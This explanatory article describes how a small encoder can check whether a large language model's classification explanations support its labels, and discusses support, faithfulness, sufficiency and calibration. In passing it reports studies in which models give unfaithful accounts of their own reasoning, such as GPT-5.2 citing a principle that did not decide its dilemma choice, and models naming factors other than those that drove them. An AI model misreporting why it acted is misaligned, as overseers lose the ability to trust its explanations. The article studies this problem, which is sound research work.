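# Using a smaller model to check whether a large language model's explanations support its classification labels

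## Classifiers that explain themselves and the small model that reads the explanation

Text classification means sorting pieces of writing into a fixed set of categories, such as spam and not spam, or threat and insult. For a long time, automating it meant training a model on thousands of examples that people had labelled by hand. A large language model (LLM), a program that generates text one fragment at a time, can classify text from written instructions instead. This saves most of the hand-labelling and makes the rules easier to change. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* contrasts this approach with conventional classifiers, which must be retrained whenever the policy behind their labels changes.

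An LLM can also write an explanation for each label, a sentence or two of free text that many papers call a rationale. A team that labels a million posts cannot read every explanation, and a fluent explanation may not fit its label. One remedy is to give each explanation, without the classified text, to a second, smaller model, the checker, which estimates how likely each label is. If the checker rates a label other than the LLM's as most likely, or rates all labels as equally likely, the explanation gives the LLM's label little support.

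### Asking for a label and an explanation

A moderation team might label each post as a threat, an insult or neither. One post reads, "Come near my shop again and see what happens". The LLM receives a prompt containing an instruction, the three labels (usually with definitions) and the post. *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026), which compares prompting methods on five classification datasets, uses a nearly minimal prompt that tells the model to classify the text into one of the predefined categories and output exactly one label.

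To get an explanation as well, the team asks for one and specifies an output format that a program can parse, usually JSON, which puts each part of the answer in a named field. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which covers an LLM specialised in content moderation, gives a typical sample answer with fields for the verdict, the policy category, the rules that apply, a confidence level and, finally, a one-sentence rationale. The guide recommends keeping the rationale to one or two sentences or a few bullet points, without step-by-step working. The shop post would need only two fields, "label" and "explanation".

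The wording of the labelling prompt affects how much the smaller model can check. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) uses a hate-speech prompt that also has a "rationale" field, but the model has to fill it with a list of single words. A checker would have almost nothing to read in a list such as "near, shop, see". Explanations can also be missing. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) had four LLMs, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, label what teachers said in mathematics lessons and add a concise explanation wherever they found one of six teaching techniques. Of about 30,800 annotations, 518 had no explanation. A pipeline needs a rule for such items, and the obvious one is to treat them as failed checks.

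### Before the label or after it

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) sets out the possible orders in which a model can produce a label y and an explanation e for a text x. In a predict-then-explain design, the model draws the label from p(y | x) and then the explanation from p(e | x, y), so the label is fixed before the explanation begins. In an explain-then-predict design, the model draws the explanation from p(e | x) and then the label from p(y | x, e), or from the explanation alone. Some designs produce the two jointly, but an LLM generates its output from left to right, so one still comes first even when a prompt asks for both at once.

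In practice, the order of the JSON fields usually determines whether the model writes its explanation before or after its label. According to OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* documentation, fields come out in the order in which the developer's schema lists them, and Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025) announced the same behaviour for Gemini. An explanation can precede one label and still follow the most important decision. In Google's sample code for spam moderation, a "reason" field precedes the field for the type of spam, but only spam verdicts have a "reason" field; not-spam verdicts open with a "summary" instead. By the time the model writes its explanation, the field name "reason" has already fixed the verdict as spam.

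Neither putting the label first nor putting the explanation first reliably gives more accurate labels. On film reviews, *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) measured 88% accuracy with the label first, 85% with the explanation first and 92% with no explanation. However, its explanations were importance scores for every word, which are an unusual basis for reasoning. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) asked models to support their labels with passages from the input. The order made a significant difference for GPT-4 on three of five datasets, mostly in favour of putting the label first, but made no significant difference for Gemini 1.5.

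Newer studies compare reasoning before the label with no reasoning. Guo and colleagues found typical gains of 1 to 3% on larger models, but results on small models varied widely. GPT-4o-mini's macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives every label equal weight, rose from 82.75 to 86.73 on news topics, while Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 70.19 to 61.97 on irony. In *Task Complexity Matters* (2026), reasoning helped in 12 of 14 comparisons on fine-grained emotion labels and gave mixed results on simpler sentiment tasks. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a Qwen model labeled TikTok comments for hate speech with and without reasoning, and classifiers trained on the two sets of labels scored within 0.008 macro-F1 of each other. Reasoning first is worth trying when the labels are hard to tell apart; otherwise a team can choose the order for other reasons.

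Faithfulness, meaning whether the explanation reflects what made the LLM choose its label, looks like one such ground. An explanation that comes first could have influenced the label, but it need not have. The experiments in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) recovered a model's final answer from its internal activations before it had written any reasoning, and pushing the activations along the direction used to recover the answer made the model change it. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) warns against treating every answer that researchers can read out early as a decision already made. The steering result is harder to dismiss on those grounds because it involved changing the activations, not just reading them. Models that reason privately add a further complication. gpt-oss-safeguard works through the policy in a separate reasoning channel before it writes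 any JSON, so the label and the short rationale that follows it both come after a longer text that the checker would normally not receive.

A checker can read explanations whether the LLM writes the label or the explanation first, but a mismatch between the two probably means something different in each case. If the LLM writes the label "insult" first, one would expect its explanation to lean towards insult. If the explanation points to threat anyway, it reflects the content of the post despite the label. If the explanation comes first, a mismatch means that the LLM gave its reasons and then chose a label that they do not favour.

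### What an encoder model does

An encoder is a neural network that turns a whole text into numbers that represent its content, but does not write text itself. Devlin and colleagues introduced the best-known one in *BERT* (2018). Earlier language models had processed text in one direction only, whereas BERT relates each word to the words on both sides of it. It learned to do this by predicting hidden parts of a text, about 15% of the total, from what surrounds them. Developers then fine-tune the model by adjusting all its parameters on labelled examples of their task.

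*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes how such a model classifies. The software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), puts a special marker token in front and turns each token into a vector, which in the base version of BERT is a list of 768 numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, twelve in that version. In each layer, every token's vector takes in information from all the others. After the last layer, the vector at the marker's position stands for the text as a whole. A small final component, the classification head, multiplies that vector by a table of learned weights and produces one score s per label. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

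pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

For instance, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for threat, insult and neither become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities always add up to one, so one label's probability can rise only if another's falls. A new head starts with arbitrary weights, so its output is meaningless until it is trained on explanations with known labels.

These models are small. BERT has 110 million parameters in its base version and 340 million in its large one, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), while the Qwen model that labelled the TikTok comments has 122 billion. The same paper still recommends encoders where the input has a bounded length and the output is a label. *DeBERTa* (2020) improved on BERT by representing a word's content and its position with separate vectors. The base model of DeBERTa's third version has about 184 million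 parameters, according to *Detecting the Machine* (2026). *UltraBERT* (2026) reports a 150-million-parameter encoder that classifies as well as RoBERTa-large, an older model 2.3 times its size.

An encoder costs less to run than an LLM because it is smaller and because it produces its probabilities in a single pass, while an LLM generates its answer token by token. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) compared the costs of both on four standard datasets. At January 2026 rates, three fine-tuned encoders cost between $5 and $33 per million texts on two rented processor cores. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since superseded, cost between $192 and $2,702 per million texts for answers of one to five tokens. Adding a 40-token explanation for each text would increase the cost per million texts by $400, at GPT-4o's price of $10 per million output tokens.

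The dataset of short film-review sentences gives the fairest estimate of a checker's cost and speed, because explanations are short too. Encoders cost $5 to $8 per million texts on that dataset, while GPT-4o cost $192, or roughly $590 with explanations added. Checking every explanation would therefore add about 1% to the labelling cost, so there is little reason to check only a sample. Median response times were 98 to 147 milliseconds for the encoders and 326 to 1,394 for the LLMs. The encoders' speed advantage shrank on full-length reviews, where GPT-4o answered faster than two of the three encoders, but a checker does not need to read texts that long.

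An encoder also gives its owner direct access to the probabilities. Valdes Gonzalez points out that commercial LLM services typically return only the chosen answer, or likelihood figures that users cannot compare across providers and model versions.

### The procedure

For each item the steps are as follows.

1. The LLM receives the post and returns a label and an explanation.
2. A program extracts the explanation and passes it to the checker, without the post and without the label field.
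3. The checker returns a probability for each of the possible labels.
4. The program compares those probabilities with the LLM's label. If the checker puts most of its probability on the same label, the item passes. If not, the team acts on it: a person looks at the post, the LLM tries again, or the label counts for less when the team trains another model on the data.

Step 2 withholds the post so that the checker has to rely on the explanation. If the checker had the post, it could classify it directly and ignore the explanation, and its agreement with the LLM would then be weak evidence that the explanation supports the label.

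The idea of recovering a label from an explanation predates the LLMs that now write the explanations. Camburu's thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) used e-SNLI, a dataset in which people explain why one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Camburu observed that a reader can easily tell the label from such an explanation, and trained a model to predict the label from the explanation alone. That model was the second half of an explain-then-predict classifier, so the label depended on the explanation by design. An ordinary LLM's label may not depend on its explanation, so a separate, smaller model checks whether the explanation would have led to the same label.

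Later studies cover only parts of the procedure. The closest is by Ahtisham and colleagues, whose classifiers read only the LLM's explanation. However, these classifiers used word counts instead of an encoder, and they predicted whether the label was right, not which label the explanation supported. Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, compared explanations from the LLM DeepSeek-R1 with words that a simple outside model had picked out as evidence for or against the label. This is a different kind of check because the outside model worked from the input text. *xList-Hate* (2026) describes earlier hate-speech detection systems that train BERT-style encoders on LLM explanations, posts or both to classify the posts better.

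### Three explanations for one label

Suppose the LLM labels the shop post an insult. The post contains no insulting word and belittles nobody, and most readers would call it a threat. The LLM might attach any of these explanations:

- **A:** "The writer warns of harm if the reader returns."
- **B:** "The tone and content fit this category."
- **C:** "It is an insult because it is insulting."

Explanation A describes the post accurately, but it describes a threat and gives no reason to choose "insult". *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) reports this kind of mismatch in an experiment where GPT-5-mini judged a grader's assessment. The model rejected the grader's claim in its rationale, then judged the assessment correct. The study did not measure how often this happened. For a moderation team, A is the most useful of the three failures, because the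 explanation also hints at the correct label.

Explanation B would fit "threat", "insult" or "neither" equally well. It mentions tone and content without describing either, and "this category" refers to whatever label was assigned. Someone who read only the explanation could not tell which label that was. The label may still be correct, but the explanation is no evidence that it is.

Explanation C contains the label but gives no reason for it, citing no abusive word, target or other feature of the post. This is label leakage, and it undermines the procedure because a checker that reads C will easily choose "insult" and the item will pass. One precaution is to forbid leakage in the prompt. In *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (2025), the prompt prohibited explanations from containing the label or hinting at it. A word search can easily find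 explanations that contain the label, but the ban on hinting is much harder to enforce because any good reason for calling a post an insult also hints that it is one.

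## What it means for an explanation to support a label

An explanation supports a label if a reader who knew what every label means, but saw only the explanation, would find that label more likely than any other. Let e be the explanation, ŷ the LLM's label and q(y | e) the probability that such a reader would give to label y after reading e. Then e supports ŷ when

q(ŷ | e) > q(y | e) for every other label y,

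and a wider margin means stronger support. "The writer is angry" makes "threat" more likely than it was before, but it does the same for "insult", so it does little to favour either over the other. The checker stands in for this reader. Its probabilities are only estimates of support, and a badly trained checker will estimate badly.

*FRAME* (Chan, Nie and colleagues, 2022) examines rationale-label consistency, which is closely related to support. Researchers usually measure it by how much more accurately a person or a second model predicts the original model's label when given the explanation. Unlike the checker, this predictor also sees the input. *FRAME* starts from the axiom that an explanation consisting only of the predicted label must get the highest score, because nothing is more consistent with a label than the label itself. Support has the same property, so an explanation that leaks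 its label can score as high as any other.

### Support, grounding, correctness and faithfulness

An explanation can strongly support a label even if the explanation is false, the label is wrong, or the LLM chose the label for other reasons. Whether any of these is the case depends on information that the checker is not given.

| Property | Question | What a reviewer needs to answer it |
|---|---|---|
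| Support | Does the explanation, read alone, point to the LLM's label over the others? | The explanation and the label definitions |
| Grounding | Are the explanation's claims about the post true? | The explanation and the post |
| Correctness | Is this the right label for the post? | The post and the label definitions |
| Faithfulness | Does the explanation reflect what made the LLM choose the label? | The LLM's behaviour on other posts, or its internal activations |

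Suppose the LLM labels the shop post an insult because "the writer calls the reader a worthless thief". Read alone, that explanation strongly supports the label, so the checker would pass the item, even though the writer never called the reader that and the label is wrong.

*The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022) describes two errors by InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. In the first, a question asked how many chapters a certain manga has, and the accompanying text gave 24 for that manga and 64 for a different title. InstructGPT explained that the manga has 64 chapters and answered 64, so its explanation supported its answer but contradicted the text. In the second, InstructGPT correctly copied from another text that George Atzerodt was born in 1835 and Andrew Johnson in 1808, then named Atzerodt as the older man. This explanation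 matched the text but supported the other answer.

Ye and Durrett also counted such cases on synthetic questions, where simple rules could judge every explanation. When InstructGPT answered first, 95.2% of its explanations entailed the answer, but only 51.6% were true to the text. When it explained first, 64.8% entailed the answer and 72.8% were true to the text. Answering first therefore made its explanations more likely to support the answer but less likely to be true to the text. These rates are out of date. When text-davinci-002, a slightly later model, answered first, 83.2% of its explanations were true to the text, and current models probably misreport such short texts even less often.

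Even a true explanation can support a wrong label by leaving something out. Suppose the post is "You're dead when I get home. Who finished the ice cream?" and the LLM labels it a threat because "the writer tells the reader that they will be dead when the writer gets home". The explanation is accurate and supports "threat", but it omits the question about ice cream, and most moderators would choose "neither". An LLM can also give a correct label with an empty explanation. The definition leaves open whether unsupported labels are wrong more often, which experiments can test. By contrast, *The Sufficiency-Conciseness Trade-off in LLM Self-Explanation from an Information Bottleneck Perspective* (2026) defines a sufficient explanation as one that can justify the correct answer, so a good argument for a wrong label would not count.

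Faithfulness is the hardest of the four to check. Suppose every example of a threat in the LLM's prompt came from a shopkeeper, and the LLM labels any post that mentions a shop as a threat. For the shop post, it answers "threat" and writes, "The writer warns of harm if the reader returns." The label is right, and the explanation is true and supports it. But the warning didn't affect the label, since the LLM would also answer "threat" to "Come by my shop again, we have new stock". Nobody could discover this from the post, label and explanation alone.

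*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case with GPT-5.2. The researchers gave the model a dilemma in which a vehicle would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that, with equal numbers on both sides, it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men. The principle fully supports the original choice, but it cannot be what decided that choice. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

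An explanation can accurately describe a model's reasoning without having helped to produce the answer, a distinction Mayne and colleagues make in their own summary of their work. If the LLM writes its label first, the explanation comes too late to influence the label, but the reasons it gives may still be the ones that led to the label.

### The argument from support to faithfulness

It is tempting to treat a supported label as one whose reasons are known. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

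1. A reader who sees only the explanation would choose the LLM's label.
2. The LLM would get from that explanation to a label in much the same way as the reader.
3. So the LLM could have chosen its label for the reasons in the explanation.
4. The LLM did choose its label for those reasons.
5. So the explanation is faithful.

The checker provides evidence only for the first premise. That the reader and the LLM reason alike is a strong assumption, and Chan and colleagues point out that earlier studies made it implicitly whenever they used one language model to stand in for another. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that a related assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, fails for LLMs. A single LLM can give different answers and explanations for the same input on different runs, and equally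 accurate models can produce quite different explanations. There is even less reason to assume that a small encoder reasons like the LLM. It may have learned only that the word "warns" tends to accompany "threat".

Even a checker that reasoned exactly like the LLM couldn't distinguish the reasons that could have produced the label from those that did. In the imaginary shopkeeper case, the LLM could have labelled the post a threat because of the warning, but that wasn't its reason. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, explain how this can happen. A large model that learns both to label and to imitate human explanations might become good at both without using the same information for each. Its explanations would then fit its labels because the human explanations it imitates usually fit the human labels.

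In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) measured how far the reasons models give for a decision differ from the factors that influenced it. They had eight Claude, GPT and Gemini models make a decision and name the three factors that had influenced it most. Then they changed one factor at a time and counted how often the decision changed. In one task, the models matched clients to financial advisors using 18 facts about each client. In 57.6% of responses, at least one unnamed fact had more influence than the weakest of the three the model had named. The figure was 25.8% in the other task, scoring prompts for risk, which is closer to content moderation. There, the models most often cited attempts to bypass a model's safety rules, although harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more effect on the scores. A checker would presumably accept any of these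 as a good reason for a high risk score.

Those percentages need some care because each influence score came from at most three trials, and the comparison sets the strongest unnamed factor against the weakest named one. With 15 unnamed facts per client, one will sometimes come out ahead by luck. Prompts in the risk task contained only three or four risk factors, which left few unnamed ones, so the lower percentage there doesn't show that the models explained themselves better. Herrewijnen and colleagues object more generally to tests that alter the input, because removing a comma can change an LLM's answer, and an LLM may still predict a sentiment after every sentiment-bearing word has been removed. But there is no obvious substitute. Researchers at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, note on the company's Alignment Science Blog that the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown,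 so they judge explanations by how well the explanations predict what the model does on altered inputs.

### Whether a faithful explanation must support its label

Even if an explanation's support for a label does not show that the explanation is faithful, a lack of support might show that it is unfaithful. Zhao and Daumé argue in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness* that an explanation of why a model chose one answer has to count against the alternative, so an explanation that supports both answers equally cannot be faithful. In their example, GPT-4 had to explain why a hotel review was genuine and, separately, why it was fake, and both explanations cited the review's very positive language. Zhao and Daumé scored explanations from Llama-2, Mistral and Yi-1.5 with PEX, which measures how much more strongly an explanation supports the model's answer than its negation. Between 62% and 86%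 of the explanations failed, "logically implying that they are also unfaithful".

Applying this to explanation-only scoring is difficult because explanations often depend on the text they explain. "The second sentence reverses the first" could be a faithful account of why an LLM labelled "I'll burn your shop down. Joking, see you at lunch" as "neither", or of why it labelled "Lovely shop. Shame if it burned down" as a threat. Without the post, the explanation supports neither label. Wiegreffe and colleagues cite a shorter example from e-SNLI, "A woman is not a person", which could accompany either a pair in which one sentence follows from the other or a pair in which the sentences contradict each other.

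To measure how much the missing text matters, they also trained one copy of T5, a 220-million-parameter model, to predict the correct answer from a human-written explanation alone, and another to predict it from the explanation and the input together. Adding the input raised accuracy from 97.7% to 98.7% on e-SNLI, and from 84.8% to 90.4% and from 68.6% to 80.8% on two versions of a commonsense quiz. The e-SNLI gap is probably small because its annotators were asked to write self-contained explanations. A moderation team can give its LLM the same instruction, which makes it more informative when an explanation doesn't support its label.

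Even if explanations were self-contained, an LLM could still fail the check by accurately reporting a bad reason. If it labels a post a threat because the post mentions a shop, the faithful explanation is "the post mentions a shop", and no sensible checker would find that this supports "threat". An LLM that gave a plausible reason instead of its real one would do better on the check.

Zhao and Daumé can answer both objections because their scorer reads the review and is the same model that made the prediction. If that model treats an irrelevant detail as evidence, its probabilities should reflect that. So the necessity claim is reasonable when it concerns how the LLM itself would judge the explanation when it can also see the input. It does not apply to a different model that sees only the explanation. For a moderation team, a lack of support is a good reason to look at the item, but it doesn't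 prove that the explanation is unfaithful.

### Sufficiency depends on the range of inputs

Researchers have a stricter way to ask whether an explanation accounts for an output, which they call sufficiency. *ERASER* (2019) applied the idea to explanations made of words taken from the input, and asked whether those words carry enough signal for a prediction on their own. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) gives a formal version. Let f(x) be the label that a model gives to input x, and let S be the set of features that the explanation picks out. S is sufficient if

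Pr[ f(z) = f(x) | z and x agree on S ] ≥ δ, with z drawn from a distribution D.

Among inputs that share the selected features but may differ in everything else, at least a fraction δ must get the same label as the original input. The whole input always passes this test, since nothing is left to vary.

A free-text explanation doesn't select a fixed set of features, so *What LLMs explain is not what they believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, 2026) generalises the definition of sufficiency. It replaces the set of inputs that share features with the set of all inputs that could have the same explanation. The paper proves that if the model's output varies within this larger set, the explanation can be sufficient under one distribution of inputs and insufficient under another.

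The explanation "The writer warns of harm if the reader returns" fits the shop post, but it also fits "Don't go back into the cellar, the gas could kill you". Suppose the same LLM is used on two sites, and it labels menacing posts "threat" and safety notices "neither". If 98% of the posts that fit the explanation on the first site are menacing, the explanation almost determines the label. If the second site is a building safety forum where 90% of the posts that fit are safety notices, only one in ten of them gets the label "threat", so the same explanation gives that label little support.

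Anyone who wants to test an LLM's explanations for sufficiency therefore has to choose a distribution, and Nguyen and colleagues let the LLM supply it. Their score, SCSuff (short for self-consistent sufficiency), works like this:

1. The LLM receives an input and produces an output.
2. The LLM explains that output.
3. The LLM receives the explanation and writes alternative inputs that would fit it.
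4. The LLM produces an output for each alternative, and the researchers compare the distribution of these outputs with the original one.

For the shop post, the LLM might use its explanation to write "Come back and you'll regret it" and a dozen similar posts. If it labels nearly all of them as threats, the explanation contained what mattered. This test is lenient because the LLM itself determines what its explanation could refer to. Even so, the explanations were generally insufficient, and Nguyen and colleagues found that the scores correlated only weakly with model size, accuracy or the entropy of the output. An earlier abstract on the ICML 2026 conference page, titled *Sufficiency is Relative*, reported no correlation. Either result gives little reason to expect larger and more accurate models to fix the problem by themselves.

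SCSuff and the checker can give different results for the same explanation. The checker estimates which label a reader would infer from the explanation, whereas SCSuff tests whether the LLM gives the same label to other inputs that fit it. For example, "The writer warns of harm if the reader returns" could get the highest score from a checker but fail SCSuff if the LLM then wrote safety notices that fit the explanation and labeled them "neither".

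### Explanations that help to predict an LLM

Mayne and colleagues, whose study contains the swerving vehicle, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. They tested 18 models on seven datasets, most of which consist of short profiles, such as that of a patient who may or may not have heart disease. They paired each profile with another real one from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. Five other models then saw the first profile and the original model's answer to it, and predicted its answer to the second, once with its explanation of the first answer and once without.

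The score, normalized simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%, so the NSG is 9.55 / 27.5, or about 35%. Across the 18 models, the NSG ranged from 11% to 37%. For the best models, the predictors made about a third fewer mistakes with explanations.

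Most of that gain did not depend on a model explaining its own answer. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer, the NSG fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points (from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models). The other model's explanation was therefore about nine-tenths as useful. The remaining difference appeared in all five model families, and it is better evidence than the overall gain that models have some information about their own decisions. Part of the overall gain also came from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect a changed answer too often. Explanations cut these errors by about half for three of the five predictors.

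The average doesn't show that about 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. On the moral dilemmas, the mean NSG was only 6%, compared with 43% on diabetes, and for one Gemma 3 model it was −30%, meaning predictors did better without its explanations.

These results are compatible with those of Nguyen and colleagues, mainly because the two tests have different standards. An explanation raises the NSG if it improves on a guess made without it, even if it removes only a third of the mistakes. To be sufficient, it has to determine the output almost completely. Suppose an LLM reports that it diagnosed heart disease because of the patient's age. That helps an observer predict a different diagnosis for a younger but otherwise similar patient. But if the LLM invents a range of patients of the same age, with different symptoms and blood pressure,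 its diagnoses may vary widely, in which case the explanation is insufficient.

The tests also use different inputs. Mayne and colleagues used inputs that differed in at most two features from a profile the predictors could read, so the explanation only had to account for small changes. SCSuff keeps only the explanation from the original input, and the alternatives can be very different from that input. The theorem of Nguyen and colleagues implies that this difference between the tests could reverse a verdict on its own.

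The checker is not given the posts, but its scores also depend on which posts its training explanations were written about. If those posts came from quarrels between neighbours, the checker will probably treat "warns of harm" as a sign of a threat on the building-safety forum too.

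## How to build a checker that never sees the input

A checker that can read the post may classify it and ignore the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that language models do this readily. They asked LLMs to predict the labels another classifier had given to a set of test texts, with and without explanations of how it had labelled other texts. The classifier had mislabelled half of the test texts, so an LLM that always gave the correct label would match it 50% of the time. Given only the text, a task description and the label names, the LLMs still matched more than 70% of its labels on several datasets, so they must have shared at least 40% of its mistakes. Adding explanations changed their predictions only slightly, though an explanation of the test text itself would be more informative than explanations of other texts.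 On film reviews, the predictions almost always matched the correct label, whatever else the prompt contained.

Letting the checker see the input does more harm in some tasks than in others. In *Entailed Opinion Matters*, Kumar, Garg and colleagues (2025) trained encoders to fact-check claims and gave them LLM-written justifications for and against each claim. On one dataset, an encoder scored 0.88 macro-F1 with the claim and both justifications, but only 0.46 with the claim alone. A claim rarely shows whether it is true, so the first encoder had to use the justifications. In moderation, the post usually contains most of what a classifier needs, so letting the checker see it does more harm.

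A checker that can't see the post can't tell when an explanation cites an insult the post doesn't contain, and it will mark down explanations that depend on the post. Asking the LLM for self-contained explanations reduces the second problem. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) includes a similar instruction for a model to make sure that a verifier can follow its reasoning to the same answer, although the verifier in that study also received the question. The obvious risk is that the LLM will comply by stating the label in its explanation.

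Poché and colleagues also tested the opposite approach, leaving the text visible and replacing the label names with "Class_0", "Class_1" and so on. Hiding the names replaced one shortcut with another, because an "explanation" that only revealed which name belonged to which number then beat every genuine explanation method of its type.

### An encoder trained on explanations

The most direct design is a classifier whose only input is the explanation.

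1. Collect explanations from the LLM and attach a label to each.
2. Set some of them aside for calibration and testing.
3. Give the rest, without the posts, to an encoder with a new classification head, and adjust its parameters to reduce the loss below.
4. Give the trained encoder a new explanation and take the softmax probabilities as its scores.

The usual loss is cross-entropy. For n explanations e₁ to eₙ with labels y₁ to yₙ, it is

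L = −(1/n) Σᵢ log q(yᵢ | eᵢ)

An explanation adds 0.40 to the sum if the encoder gives its label a probability of 0.67, and 2.41 if the probability is 0.09. Training therefore mostly corrects the encoder's predictions for explanations whose labels it gave a low probability.

This design works well on explanations that people wrote. The classifier in *e-SNLI* (2018), an older type of network than BERT, recovered the label from the explanation alone in 96.83% of cases. *e-SNLI-VE* (2020) did the same for sentences about images and reached 90.55% balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each label. But on explanations generated by another network, the *e-SNLI* classifier's labels were right only about 82% of the time. Some of those explanations presumably argued for the wrong label, and others may have confused a classifier trained only on human writing. A team can avoid the second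 problem by training the checker on explanations from the LLM it will check.

*Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models (LLMs) in Learning on Graphs* (2023) comes closest to testing an encoder on LLM explanations alone. It follows *Harnessing Explanations* (2023), which classified research papers by fine-tuning one small language model on titles and abstracts and another on an LLM's explanations. The later study used DeBERTa as the small model and a 2023 version of ChatGPT as the LLM, and passed DeBERTa's output to several simple classifiers. The figures below are for the classifier that ignored links between papers.

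| Dataset and number of labelled papers | Accuracy from the original text | Accuracy from the explanation alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cora, few | 31.0% | 63.0% |
| PubMed, few | 53.7% | 76.9% |
| Cora, many | 78.2% | 80.4% |
| PubMed, many | 94.7% | 87.8% |

Explanations helped most when labelled papers were scarce, probably because an explanation is much closer to the label than an abstract is. But on PubMed with few labels, DeBERTa seems to have missed much of what the explanations conveyed. It reached 93.3% when it received ChatGPT's predictions directly, and the explanations still contained those predictions. An undertrained checker could likewise find little support where there is plenty. With many labels, accuracy on PubMed varied by almost 15 points either way, so it is worth training a checker several times and comparing the results.

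These studies measured how often the encoder found the correct category. No published study appears to have taken the remaining step of comparing an explanation-only encoder's probabilities with the LLM's own label.

### Whose labels to train on

Training with cross-entropy pushes the checker's probability for a label towards that label's frequency among similar explanations in the training data, so the choice of labels determines what the probability means.

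Suppose an LLM labels 900 posts as threats and 100 as insults, and explains all 1,000 labels with something like "the writer warns of harm". Moderators label the same posts and find 800 threats and 200 harmless jokes, which they mark "neither". A checker trained on the LLM's labels will learn to assign such explanations a probability of about 0.9 for threat and 0.1 for insult. One trained on the moderators' labels will assign about 0.8 for threat and 0.2 for neither. A person who read only the explanations would label nearly all the posts as threats.

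When the checker is trained on the LLM's own labels, its score measures how typical a label is for that LLM, given the explanation it wrote. These labels require no extra annotation, and every post has one. Training on them lets the checker catch occasional errors, such as a rare "insult" label after an explanation that describes a warning of harm, but not consistent ones. If the LLM labeled most warnings of harm as insults, the checker would learn this pattern and pass those labels.

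If the checker is trained on human labels, its score estimates how likely each label is to be correct, given the explanation. This reveals the LLM's habitual errors, but it mixes how well the explanation supports a label with how reliable such explanations are. If the LLM often invents insults, the checker will learn that "the writer calls the reader a thief" tends to accompany harmless posts, and will give "insult" a low score even though the explanation clearly supports it. That may be an advantage for a team that mainly wants to find errors. *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) goes further and trains a small verifier on reasoning marked right or wrong using known answers. Such a verifier can reject an explanation but doesn't identify which label the explanation favours.

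Training on LLM labels can also make a classifier's predictions unstable, as *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) reports for encoders. Filtering the labels by entropy did not work well, while a consistency-based method seemed to work but had a drawback. Those encoders read the original texts, whereas a checker reads explanations by the same LLM that chose the labels. The labels should therefore be easier for it to learn, though nobody seems to have measured this.

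Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé (2025) provide another source of targets in *SMARTER*. They had language models explain each social media post once for the correct label and once for every incorrect one, then used the explanations to improve the models' own classifications. A checker could learn from the same explanations, with the label requested in the prompt as the target. That target comes closer to support than either of the others because it is the label the explanation was meant to argue for, whether or not the argument is right. A team would have to discard explanations with discrepant labels, which occurred for 42 of 384 posts when Nghiem and colleagues asked two models to argue for the correct labels.

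Whichever targets a team chooses, it can test the checker on a few hundred explanations that people have labelled without seeing the posts. This is the most direct way to measure support, and it takes fairly little time when the explanations are short.

### Scoring explanations the checker has not seen

An encoder with over 100 million parameters can memorise many of its training examples. Suppose the LLM labelled the shop post an insult and wrote, "The writer warns of harm if the reader returns." If that pair is in the training data, with the LLM's label as the target, training teaches the encoder to answer "insult" when given this sentence. The checker may then miss the mismatch between the explanation and the label.

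The standard solution is cross-fitting, which still gives every item a score:

1. Divide the explanations into, say, five equal parts.
2. Train a checker on four parts and use it to score the fifth.
3. Repeat this four times with a new checker, leaving out a different part each time.

Copies of the same post belong in the same part, and so do identical or nearly identical explanations. Otherwise the checker can still recognise an item from a duplicate or near-duplicate in another part. This matters more for explanations than for posts because LLMs reuse their own phrases.

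The scores also need calibration, meaning that stated probabilities should agree with observed frequencies. Suppose the checker gives about 0.9 to its preferred label for 200 held-out explanations, but only 150 of them have that label. The observed frequency is 0.75, so the checker is overconfident by 0.15. Expected calibration error (ECE), which *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) uses alongside accuracy, averages such gaps. It sorts N predictions into groups b by their stated confidence, and calculates

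ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

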